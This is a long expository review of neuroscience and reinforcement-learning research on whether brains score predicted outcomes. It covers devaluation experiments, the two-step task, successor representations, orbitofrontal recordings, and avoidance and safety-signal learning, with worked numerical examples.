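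The thirsty rat also has innate circuits that favour drinking, so Byrnes has to explain why they don't favour the sugar-water lever. He argues that bodily predictions, unlike valence, extend only a short way ahead, as with the cake, and that even a few extra steps before the event can weaken them. The salt arrived as soon as the signal ended, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the drink and push open a flap. At the lever, its cortex predicted the drink, but this information didn't reach the circuits that would have responded to it. Those circuits could respond once the rat was at the flap, because the drink was then close enough.

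Byrnes illustrates the difference with Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth, he gagged. In Byrnes's account, the idea of watermelon still had, from a distance, the high valence that Dickinson had learned before he was sick, and only the nearby fruit produced a strong prediction of nausea. Gagging then lowered the valence of watermelon, so he wouldn't have set out for it again.

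In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn at the mere idea of watermelon, so some bodily predictions must respond to thoughts alone, at least in people. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several assessors for nausea and that some of them respond better to imagined events. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because each bodily prediction can now respond to a different range of events.

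Timing may not be the whole explanation. Predictions about salt and thirst might work differently even at the same distance. The rats in the salt experiment might also have been slightly short of salt at some point while eating mildly salty food, and learned that the combination was good. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but worth checking. He doesn't consider revaluation experiments a very good way to learn how the brain works, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

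A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas shows how misleading behaviour can be. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water without pressing, while others pressed for plain water and received salt water without pressing. The experimenters then made the rats crave salt and tested them with the lever disconnected. Rats that had tasted more salt water during training pressed more, but which liquid the lever had delivered made no difference. Byrnes thinks the box itself made the rats expect salt, which made almost any action that occurred to them more appealing, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. If the experimenters had trained only rats that pressed for salt water, they could easily have concluded that the rats were pressing to get it.

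### Overtraining people

Long practice has proved less effective at making people insensitive to an outcome's worth than the early rat experiments suggested. The main evidence for this effect in people is a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys for two snacks, then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of practice adjusted their presses less than those with one.

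de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that failed to produce habits through long practice. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. They practised with each warning signal either twice or 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, and responses to the other signal by 2. The students with more practice were no less flexible to any reliable degree.

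In a version with unpleasant noises, 72 people had 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each signal, with the 96 trials spread over two days. Again, people mostly stopped responding to the signal for the noise they no longer had to avoid, and those with the most practice were about as flexible as those with the least. In a third experiment, 43 people learned which key earned which coin. They practised with some pictures 32 times and with others 160 times, and then had to respond quickly to the pictures for coins that were still worth something and ignore the rest. Extra practice didn't make them respond more to the pictures for worthless coins. Two attempts to reproduce the result of the snack experiment also failed.

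These results don't prove that practice has no effect. In the experiment with shocks, a statistical comparison favoured no effect of practice by a factor of only 1.77, which is very weak evidence. Training also lasted only a few days, far less than the years people spend taking the same route to work. But the five failures do weaken the assumption that repetition steadily makes people ignore outcomes. Given these failures, De Wit and colleagues think that patients with compulsive disorders, who often keep responding for worthless outcomes, may be worse at planning for outcomes rather than more prone to habits.

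*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people who relied more on a model of the task when making choices were more sensitive when an outcome lost its worth. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a person's tendency to plan may matter as much as how often they have practised an action.

The tests on people also differ from those on rats in what they change. Disconnecting an electrode makes a shock impossible, so in Herd's formula it changes the probability of the outcome, not its value. The students therefore showed that they could use new information about what would happen, but not that they had revalued a shock. The tasks with coins and snacks are closer to the rat experiments because the outcomes themselves lose value. Even so, an experimenter can tell a person that a coin is worthless, while a rat usually has to find out for itself.

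### What a change in behaviour leaves open

An animal that keeps working for a devalued outcome may be acting out of habit, or it may be predicting the outcome and giving it an old value. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by letting the animal try the devalued outcome away from the lever and then testing it again. If it now presses less, it was predicting the outcome. Lopez and colleagues made a similar comparison between rats that had drunk plenty of water. Those that had previously tried the drink in that condition pressed less than those that hadn't. Without the first group, the rats that kept pressing would have seemed to be acting out of habit.

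An immediate change doesn't prove that the animal was planning, either. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a signal for food released less dopamine in rats as soon as they had eaten their fill, before they had experienced the signal and the food together again. A critic with one stored value per signal couldn't adjust so quickly. But *Reward Bases* explains a similar result with a critic that stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by current need:

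V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

An agent could store action values in the same way. In the example with two levers, it would store a sugar-water value of 10 for the left lever and a pellet value of 6 for the right. Once the agent had drunk its fill of sugar water, the weight for sugar water would fall from 1 to 0, so the left lever's weighted value would be 0. The agent would immediately press the right lever, without predicting what either lever would produce. It would pass the usual test as easily as an agent that plans.

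The two agents would behave differently if the experimenter changed what the levers delivered. Suppose the rat is still hungry and watches someone connect the left lever to an empty bottle. An agent that predicts outcomes can stop pressing left immediately, but the agent with weighted action values has to press and get nothing before it learns. Devaluation alone can't distinguish them, because it changes the worth of the outcome but not which lever delivers it.

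Devaluation also can't show whether the brain scores the outcome alone or the whole thought. Even the rats that had learned how little the drink was worth when they weren't thirsty still pressed at 40% of their training rate. Byrnes could explain this by the value that pressing had gained through practice, while Herd could explain it by whatever worth the drink still had or by a habit of pressing without thinking ahead. Illness and a full stomach change only the outcome's worth, so a test would still be needed in which the action itself is disliked, such as deceiving someone.

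## Do brains score outcomes at the moment of choice?

An animal that stops working for a food it no longer wants must know something about where its action leads. It might use that knowledge to predict and score the outcome at the moment it chooses, or it might have worked out the best action earlier, perhaps while resting, and now just carry it out. To find out which, researchers have designed tasks that separate planning from the use of stored values, and have recorded or silenced brain activity while animals decide.

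### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced one of the most widely used tests of planning in people. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds in a brain scanner. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and choosing B did the reverse. Each screen then offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning them, but the chances of reaching each screen never changed.

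Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the pink screen by a rare transition, and wins. For simplicity, each screen has a single value, all values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. An agent with stored action values credits the win to the choice it made. The value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so the agent chooses A again.

A planner credits the win to the pink screen, whose value rises to 0.6. It then works out where each symbol is likely to lead:

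score(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

score(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B because B is the better way to get back to the pink screen. If the person had lost on the pink screen instead, the planner would have stayed with A, and the two agents would again have chosen differently.

| What happened after choosing A | Stored action values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat A | Repeat A |
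| Common transition, no win | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat A | Switch to B |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch to B | Repeat A |

People showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected if they relied on stored action values, but its effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The first pattern was reliable in 14 of the 17 people and the second in 10; 7 people reliably showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, planning typically received 39% of the weight. People also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not they had won, which is consistent with a habit built by repetition.

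Most researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum, which resembles a reward prediction error, to stored values alone. In these scans, it also reflected the planner's predictions, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The scanner can't separate dopamine from other causes of this activity, but the result suggests that planning and the use of stored values overlap more in the brain than researchers had assumed.

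Daw and colleagues proposed that errors in a planner's predictions could train the actor, which would then store the planner's recommendations and carry them out later without further planning. A person whose brain worked this way would pass the two-step test without scoring any outcome at the moment of choice. Four later experiments, some of which kept people busy with a second task, suggested a similar arrangement in which stored values control behaviour and a world model retrains them by replaying and simulating experience.

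### Planners with the wrong model

Some of the apparent mixture may come from people misunderstanding the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare wanted to study habits, but their participants' choices fitted neither strategy, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. They decided that people had misunderstood the rules, and rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, players fly a magic carpet to one of two mountains to perform for genies, and the story explains why the carpet sometimes lands on the wrong mountain.

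With these instructions, the evidence for stored values almost disappeared. In a 2018 conference poster, Feher da Silva and Hare reported typical planning weights of 0.76 for the carpet story and 0.79 for a story about spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a larger repetition of it. Their 2020 paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concludes that people mostly plan, but often with an inaccurate model of the task.

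They also simulated planners with mistaken ideas. One had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. If all values start at 0.5 and the agent chooses A, a win after a common transition puts A ahead of B by 0.16, while a win after a rare transition puts B ahead by only 0.04. Averaged over the two, winning favours repeating A by 0.06, and losing favours switching by the same amount. In the standard analysis, this counts as a sign of stored action values, though the agent has none.

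The story doesn't make everyone plan, however. Researchers in Madrid gave the carpet version to 59 people and again found a mixture of strategies. Leaving out the few who failed questions about the rules made little difference. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action* (2020), Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues also emphasise what people know about the rules. But knowledge isn't always enough. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (2020), Konovalov and Krajbich found people who had learned the structure but didn't use it to choose.

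The test can also err in the other direction. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare show that an agent without a world model can produce the pattern that usually indicates planning under some versions of the rules. Researchers still report that people mix planning with model-free learning. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), for example, people with alcohol use disorder had an average planning weight of 0.63. People clearly use the structure of the task, but such a weight is a poor measure of how often they look ahead.

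### Storing where a state leads

Even a person who uses the structure perfectly might not look ahead step by step. A planner does a lot of work at every choice, and it could save most of this by storing which states usually follow which. Researchers call this store the *successor representation*. Its entries, M(s, s′), count how often the agent expects to be in state s′ after starting in state s, with later visits counting for less. To value a state, the agent multiplies these counts by the current rewards and adds up the results:

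V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Take a rat that always walks from an entrance to a hall and from the hall to a kitchen, where the trial ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, it learns these counts, which include the state it starts in:

| Starting in | Entrance | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the kitchen has food, worth 10, so the entrance has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the experimenter puts the rat straight into the kitchen and makes the food worthless, R(kitchen) falls to 0. The next time the rat is at the entrance, the entrance has a value of 0.81 × 0 = 0, so the rat adjusts at once, as a planner would.

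Now suppose the food is good again, but the experimenter closes the door between the hall and the kitchen, then puts the rat in the hall, where it learns that it can no longer reach the kitchen. The hall's count for the kitchen drops to 0, but the entrance's count is still 0.81 because the rat hasn't walked from the entrance since the change. The entrance keeps its value of 8.1, so the rat sets off for food it can't reach. A planner would predict the hall, then the closed door, and give the entrance a value of 0.

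The rat with stored counts can correct them only by making the walk. With a learning rate of 0.1, one trip from the entrance to the hall lowers the count from 0.81 to 0.729 and the value to 7.29. This rat learns about routes as slowly as the agent with stored action values learns about rewards.

An agent with a successor representation can therefore pass almost every test in which an outcome loses its value. It can also pass the two-step task, where the payoffs change but the routes stay the same. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a paper on teaching methods for autistic people, notes one exception. If the sequence of actions has recently changed, the agent may keep working for food after eating its fill, because its stored counts may be out of date.

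In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues tested how people respond to the two kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. They watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the final rewards or the routes to them swapped. Both swaps had the same effect on how good each starting picture was, so a planner would have changed its preference equally after either one.

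People changed their preferences more after the rewards moved than after the routes moved. They still adjusted somewhat to new routes, which a successor representation alone wouldn't allow, and they took longer to answer when the routes had changed. Mixing a planner with stored action values can't explain why people adjusted better to moved rewards, because the planner handles both changes equally well and the stored values handle neither. Momennejad and colleagues could explain it by mixing a planner with a successor representation. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and they again adjusted better to changed rewards.

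An agent of this kind does score outcomes when it chooses, because it applies their current rewards to its stored expectations, but it doesn't make a new prediction of how it will reach them. This approach also fits well with the idea of a critic trained by dopamine. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary learning from prediction errors can produce choices that look planned, as long as the critic's inputs already represent the states ahead. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, it is unknown how people acquire these stored expectations, although researchers have often assumed that people learn them from step-by-step errors, as in the example. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2021) have since reported neural evidence that people use a successor representation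 to evaluate choices.

### Looking down each path

Recordings from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, give more direct evidence that animals look ahead. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular spot, so experimenters can work out the rat's position from their activity. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. The decoded position moved ahead of the rat, down one path and then down the other.

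*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports an even more regular pattern. As rats approached a fork, hippocampal activity switched between the two upcoming paths about every eighth of a second (8 Hz). Other cells alternated in the same way between the rat's direction of travel and the opposite direction. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger near the fork but didn't seem to directly control which path the rat took.

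There is similar evidence in people. Twenty people did a version of the two-step task in a brain scanner, with faces, tools, body parts and scenes marking the places their choices could lead. Brain activity linked to the upcoming category appeared while they were still deciding, and it was associated with choices that showed planning.

These results suggest that brains predict outcomes before a choice, but not that they score them. A brain could run through both paths to keep track of where it is, or to store them in memory, without scoring either. The ventral striatum may do the scoring. In 2009 van der Meer and Redish found neurons there that fired when rats received food and also when they were at a difficult fork, with no food in sight. The activity at the fork vanished once the rats' behaviour had become automatic. We would expect this if rats score predicted outcomes only while they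 are still working out what to do.

### Values in the orbitofrontal cortex

Researchers have looked for such scores mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex. In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from this region while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, the experimenters can infer that grape is worth three times as much to it. According to the researchers' page at Washington University in St. Louis, they found three groups of neurons. One group tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, another tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, and the third tracked which juice it chose.

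The neurons that track offers are the best candidates for guiding a choice, because an animal needs the value of both options to compare them. Neurons that track the chosen juice might only record a decision the brain has already made.

In 2012 Jones and colleagues tested what kind of value depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. They first showed rats one neutral signal followed by another, without food, and then paired only the second signal with food. Normal rats afterwards looked for food when the first signal came on, although food had never followed it in training, so they must have linked it to food through the second signal. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex during the test, rats no longer did this, but they still responded to the second signal. The region was also necessary for new learning that depended on an inferred value, but not for learning that could rely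 on a stored one.

These results look like good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps an animal work out the value of an outcome when it needs to act. But the rats weren't choosing between options, and an inferred value can help an animal learn as well as decide.

### Separating choosing from learning

Most tasks can't separate the use of value in choosing from its use in learning, because the option an animal chooses is also the one it learns about. If a neuron fires more when a monkey has picked a good juice, it could be helping the monkey choose, or it could just as well be providing the expectation that the monkey will compare with the taste. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated the two uses with a version of the two-step task for rats.

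The rats poked their noses into six ports, three above and three below. A rat started each trial at the top centre port and then chose the top left or top right port. One choice made the bottom left port available 80% of the time and the bottom right port 20% of the time, and the other choice did the reverse. A sound indicated which bottom port was available, and the rat had to go there. One bottom port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. Every so often these water probabilities swapped without warning, and the rats adjusted within several trials.

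A rat in this task chooses only between the top ports and gets water only from the bottom ones. It can learn a value for each bottom port and weight those values by their probabilities, as in Herd's formula, to get a value for each top port.

Suppose the bottom left port has a learned value of 0.7 and the bottom right port 0.3. The top port that leads left 80% of the time is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other top port is worth 0.38. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex should track these calculated values if the region helps rats choose, or the learned value of the bottom port if it helps them learn.

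This formula, combined with a strong tendency to repeat past choices and some smaller biases, fitted the rats' choices well. Adding stored action values didn't improve the fit. Rats therefore seem to rely more exclusively on planning in this task than most people do in theirs.

Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. When a rat reached a bottom port, the activity of 36% of them reflected the port's learned value. At most 7% reflected the difference in value between the top ports, and at most 13% reflected the value of the top port the rat chose. On average, the signal was about 3.5 times as strong for the bottom ports as for the top ports, though for a typical neuron the ratio was about 1.6 or 1.7.

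The experimenters then used light to silence the region in nine other rats for a few seconds at a time. Silencing it while a rat was at a bottom port made the rat's next choice depend less on planning, but silencing it between the end of the drink and the next choice had no detectable effect. Four rats that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein behaved normally.

To see what the silencing had disrupted, Miller and colleagues looked at which past trials still influenced the rats. The reason is easiest to see if one rearranges the usual learning rule:

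new V = (1 − α) × old V + α × reward

The updated value combines the old value, which reflects earlier trials, with the reward from the present trial. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.4 and the old value is 0.8. A win raises the value to 0.88 and a loss lowers it to 0.48. If silencing replaces the old value with a neutral 0.5, a win gives 0.70 and a loss gives 0.30. The difference between winning and losing is still 0.40, but the rat has lost what it learned from earlier trials.

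Silencing left the influence of the current reward on the rats' choices intact but reduced the influence of rewards from the two trials before. When the experimenters weakened the calculated values in a simulated rat, its choices became noisier and every past reward lost influence. Weakening the effect of reward on learning changed only the influence of the current trial. Only the simulation with damaged expectations matched the real rats.

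Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex sends information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, and doesn't drive choice directly in this task. The rats still chose as if they had worked out where each top port would lead and how good that outcome would be, so some other part of the brain must have done the calculation or stored its result.

### Doubts and conflicting results

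All three reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the paper, wanted it to soften its claim that the region isn't necessary for choice. One pointed out that the choice signals were weak but real, and saw no reason why a region should have only one function. The reviewer compared it with a visual area where the effect of attention is about a fifth as strong as that of the image, yet nobody concludes that the area has no part in attention. The analysis also attributed to each signal only what no other variable could explain, which may have made the choice signals look smaller than they were.

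Miller and colleagues replied that they had expected to find both roles. They softened the wording, and when they removed a variable that overlapped heavily with the choice signals, the result stayed much the same. The signal for the bottom ports was also stronger in each of the six rats. These checks answer the worry about the analysis better than they answer the more general point that a small signal in the right place can still matter. The better evidence against a role in choice is that silencing the region at the moment of choice had no effect.

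Another reviewer suspected that the task itself favoured the result. The reviewer's concern was that if rats can choose partly from stored action values but need a world model to learn, damage to the world model will show up mainly in learning. Miller and colleagues replied that stored action values seemed to play no part in their rats' choices. They also got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a measure of choice that included the rats' tendency to repeat choices.

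Other experiments disagree. When monkeys and mice chose between juices, disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex on some trials disrupted their choices on those trials. The difference might be due to species, since it isn't clear which parts of the primate frontal lobe correspond to this region in rats. It might also be due to the task, because choosing between flavours could need the region in a way that choosing between different chances of getting water doesn't. But Gardner and colleagues found no effect when they silenced the region in rats choosing between familiar flavours. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, however, later found that rats needed both the region and its connection to the striatum to choose well between offers.

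Miller and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex may be necessary whenever an animal has to revise what it does, which could explain many of these results. Gardner and colleagues found that silencing it stopped rats from changing their preferences after they had eaten a lot of one flavour, or when they met a new pairing of familiar flavours. In the two-step task, a rat can revise its behaviour as soon as it learns whether there is water. A monkey facing a new pair of offers, or a rat linking a signal to food for the first time, may have to do so when it chooses. On this account, the same process would look like learning in the two-step task and like choice in the other experiments.

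The rat task also cannot show what the neurons represent. Every reward was the same drop of water, so a neuron that seemed to track value might have been tracking the chance of getting water. An animal could use such a prediction without having the common scale of value that Hayden and Niv doubt.

### What the three views can still claim

Herd can cite the rats' behaviour, which follows his formula closely, and the brain activity that traces each path before a rat chooses. He still needs to identify where in the brain a learned score for a predicted outcome enters the decision. In the simulation he built with Krueger and others, a predictor in the cortex supplied that score. The orbitofrontal cortex would be a natural candidate, but in Miller's task it seems to contribute after the outcome, when the rat is learning.

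This result counts less against Byrnes's view because he puts the value function in the striatum. Daw and colleagues saw activity there that reflected both strategies at once, which fits a single system that scores whatever the person is thinking. But if credit goes to the active thought, the top port a rat has just chosen should gain some value whenever water follows, and Miller's rats showed no sign of this. Slow learning could hide the effect, because the bottom ports swapped so often that both top ports would end up about equally attractive. The task also can't test the more distinctive part of Byrnes's view, since a rat has no reason to find poking left more distasteful than poking right.

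The tendency to repeat past choices, which was strong in rats and people and didn't depend on reward, fits the view that choosing doesn't require scoring outcomes. So does any choice that the brain prepared in advance. This view still needs a world model, because without one the rat couldn't know that a win after a rare transition is a reason to switch. But the rat could work this out at the bottom port, store the answer as an inclination to go left or right, and follow it without scoring any outcomes when it next reaches the top.

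An experimenter could test this by withholding some of the information until the last moment. Suppose a rat has learned separately what several signals mean for the bottom ports, and the experimenter shows it a new combination of them only once it is facing the top ports. The rat couldn't have prepared an answer, so if it chose well the first time, it must have worked out the better port at that moment. Silencing different brain regions during those few seconds would show where this happened.

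## How relief and safety become motivating

In most of the experiments so far, animals worked for food or water. When a rat presses a lever to avoid a shock, success means that nothing happens. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains why this is a problem. The animal gets nothing that could strengthen the response, so the response should die out. Shocks are also absent at almost every moment of a rat's life, so their absence alone can't explain why the rat presses the lever instead of grooming.

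Early psychologists missed the problem because they took avoidance for a reflex. In *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, Oleson and Cheer (2013) describe an experiment in which the psychologist John B. Watson placed electrodes under each person's palm and finger and rang a bell two seconds before each shock. Within a few trials, people moved the finger when the bell rang. Watson compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food. But moving the finger broke the circuit and prevented the shock, whereas a dog's saliva didn't affect whether food came. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, an outcome that depends on the response doesn't fit the idea of a reflex.

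### Fear and its reduction

The psychologist O. H. Mowrer offered the best-known solution in the mid-twentieth century. According to his *two-factor theory*, an animal first learns to fear the warning that comes before a shock. Any action that ends the warning then reduces the fear, and this relief strengthens the action. Because the animal experiences the relief, the theory doesn't need the absence of a shock to act as a reward. The theory still guides research on avoidance, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a 2026 review.

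Relief also has a simple form in reinforcement learning. Suppose a dog hears a tone and then gets a shock worth −8 unless it jumps over a barrier, where it is safe. Safety is worth 0, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After many shocks, the tone has a value of −8. The first time the dog jumps in time, the prediction error is:

δ = 0 + 0 − (−8) = 8

The dog has received nothing, but the outcome was better than it expected, so this error is as large as the one from an unexpected reward worth 8.

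The same error raises the value of the tone from −8 to −7.2, so the second jump produces an error of only 7.2. After ten successful jumps the tone is worth about −2.8, and after twenty about −1. As the fear fades, so does the relief from each jump. If relief maintains the jumping, the dog should eventually stop.

Real dogs were much more persistent. In work published in 1953, Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to avoid a strong shock and then tested them for another 200 trials. The dogs kept responding throughout, with no sign of weakening. About ten trials after training ended, they were responding before their bodies showed the automatic signs of fear, so a reduction in that fear could hardly be the reward. Solomon wrote that the animals learned to relax in the presence of the warning.

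A later experiment by Leon Kamin and others, which Oleson and Cheer also describe, measured fear separately from avoidance. Rats learned to press a lever for food and then to avoid shocks in a different box. When the rats were back at the lever, the experimenters occasionally played the warning signal to see how much it interrupted their pressing. Rats with the most avoidance training were interrupted less than rats with little, so fear had faded while avoidance remained strong.

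### Why avoidance persists

An actor-critic agent can keep avoiding after its fear has gone, because the critic stores how bad the tone is and the actor separately stores how inclined the dog is to jump. If the actor also learns at a rate of 0.1, the first jump adds 0.8 to the inclination and the second adds 0.72. After twenty jumps the inclination has grown by about 7, and it can never grow by more than 8. Later errors are too small to strengthen it much, but they don't weaken it. Only a negative error would weaken it, and a jump that leads to safety is never worse than the dog expected.

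In two-factor theory, a missing reward makes an action fade, whereas in the actor-critic model the action fades only if the outcome is worse than predicted. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008) based *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* on this kind of prediction error. In the model, if the shock is still connected and the dog fails to jump when the tone is worth −1, the shock produces an error of −8 − (−1) = −7. This lowers the tone's value to −1.7 and makes the dog less inclined to stay where it is.

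*Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, accepts the general outline of such models but criticises them for leaving out innate defences. A frightened rat may freeze, flee or jump without having learned to, and it learns avoidance quickly when the required response is something it would do anyway. Innate reactions can also make matters worse. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys pulled at their leashes whenever they got a shock and apparently couldn't stop, even though pulling brought the next shock sooner. An agent governed only by learned values would have learned not to pull.

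The review's other criticism concerns control. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks were later slow to escape shocks when they could, which became known as *learned helplessness*. In a related experiment, one of two animals could end the shocks for both. After an hour, the results were consistent with raised dopamine in the animal with control and lowered dopamine in its partner. A value based only on the shocks couldn't explain the difference, because both animals got shocks at the same times.

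Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a more cognitive explanation in 1973. The animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. In the notation for scoring outcomes:

score(stay) = 1 × (−8) = −8

score(jump) = 1 × 0 = 0

The dog keeps jumping because it never stays long enough to find out that the shock has gone. It can also jump calmly because it confidently expects to be safe. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a 2025 review, makes a similar point about people with anxiety, who have little reason to test whether a threat is real when avoiding it is easy. The review also suggests that their avoidance keeps producing relief however often the feared event fails to happen. This doesn't follow from the simple critic, whose relief had nearly disappeared after twenty jumps, so something would have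 to maintain the fear for the relief to continue.

### Sounds that mean safety

So far, safety has had a value of 0 and has been attractive only because the alternative was worse. But a *safety signal*, such as a tone that always accompanies a shock-free period, might become a reward that animals work for.

Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, gave seven rats two levers. Pressing either one prevented shocks and brought five seconds of safety, but only one also produced a sound during those seconds. The rats pressed the lever with the sound more, and their preference followed the sound when the experimenters switched it to the other lever and back. They still favoured the sound in a session without shocks. In a second experiment, with a single lever, removing the sound made the rats press less to avoid shocks.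 It also made them press more during the safe seconds, presumably because they could no longer tell they were safe.

*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* reports evidence for the effect in people too. In its five experiments, participants could produce signals by responding. People might respond just to make something appear on the screen, so three of the experiments compared the trained signal with a new one. Participants responded more for the trained signal only when the new one differed from it in both color and shape, which suggests that a sense of safety spreads easily to similar things.

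A critic can explain why a sound with a value of 0 is attractive. Suppose being in the box is worth −3 because a shock could come at any time. When a press produces the sound, the error is 0 − (−3) = 3, which strengthens pressing. In a cage where the rat has never had a shock, the same sound would produce an error of 0 and would not strengthen pressing. Fernando and colleagues reach the same conclusion through an older theory, in which the brain has one system for good things and another for bad things, and each inhibits the other. A safety signal quiets the second system, which releases the first, but only if the animal was already afraid. This may be why some earlier attempts failed to train rats to perform a new action for a safety signal away from any threat.

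The experimenters then tested whether rats predict the sound when they press. They played the sound to some rats while they were on morphine, which should make it more pleasant, and gave other rats the sound and the morphine separately. Later, without the drug, the rats that had heard the sound on morphine pressed more for it than the others did. Amphetamine did not have this effect.

In the last experiment, pressing produced no sound for the first ten minutes of the test, and the two groups pressed equally often during that time. Once the sound returned, the rats for which it had become more pleasant pressed more. They evidently valued the sound more, but this did not affect their pressing until they heard it again. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the sound had strengthened a habit. But they had trained the rats for about a month, and they suggest that rats with less training might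 have pressed in order to hear the sound.

### Dopamine when danger passes

If relief is a positive prediction error, dopamine should rise when an animal escapes danger. In a 2012 study, Oleson, Cheer and others measured dopamine many times a second in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. A light came on and a lever appeared two seconds before a series of shocks. A rat could avoid the shocks by pressing the lever within those two seconds, or end them by pressing it later. Either way, the rat then had 20 seconds of safety, marked by a tone.

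The researchers began recording once the rats were avoiding the shocks on about half the trials. On trials when a rat went on to avoid the shocks, dopamine rose when the light came on, and the rat went straight to the lever. On trials when it failed to avoid them, dopamine fell and the rat hesitated, apparently frozen with fear. During the safety tone, dopamine rose by about the same amount whether the rat had avoided the shocks or only ended them.

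The rise during the tone fits the idea of relief. If the rats avoid the shocks half the time and a failure is worth −8, the light is worth −4, so reaching safety, which is worth 0, produces a prediction error of +4. With more training, the light should come to predict safety and the response to the tone should fade. Oleson and Cheer note that nobody had yet followed the signals through training to check this. If the response never faded, the tone would be serving as confirmation that the danger was over, whether or not the rat already expected this.

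The difference in dopamine at the light is harder for a simple critic to explain, because a critic that scored only the light would respond the same way on every trial. The brain may have been scoring the light together with the press the rat was about to make. Byrnes's view allows for this, since a thought can include both, but so does the view that the brain stores a value for pressing when the light is on. Alternatively, dopamine may have varied from trial to trial for other reasons, and a rise may have made the rat more likely to press.

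*A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value and Causally Influences the Demand* (2018) supports a causal role for dopamine signals in avoidance. It also raises the possibility that these signals have more to do with starting to move than with expecting safety. An experiment in which an animal has to keep still to prevent a shock could help separate the two explanations. Dopamine should fall in that experiment if it is tied to starting to move, whereas expected relief should raise it whether the animal has to move or keep still.

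Blocking dopamine receptors reliably stops rats from avoiding shocks but has little effect on their ability to end a shock that has already begun. Rats seem to need dopamine less when they are already in pain than when they have to act on a warning. Researchers have used this difference for decades to screen potential antipsychotic drugs.

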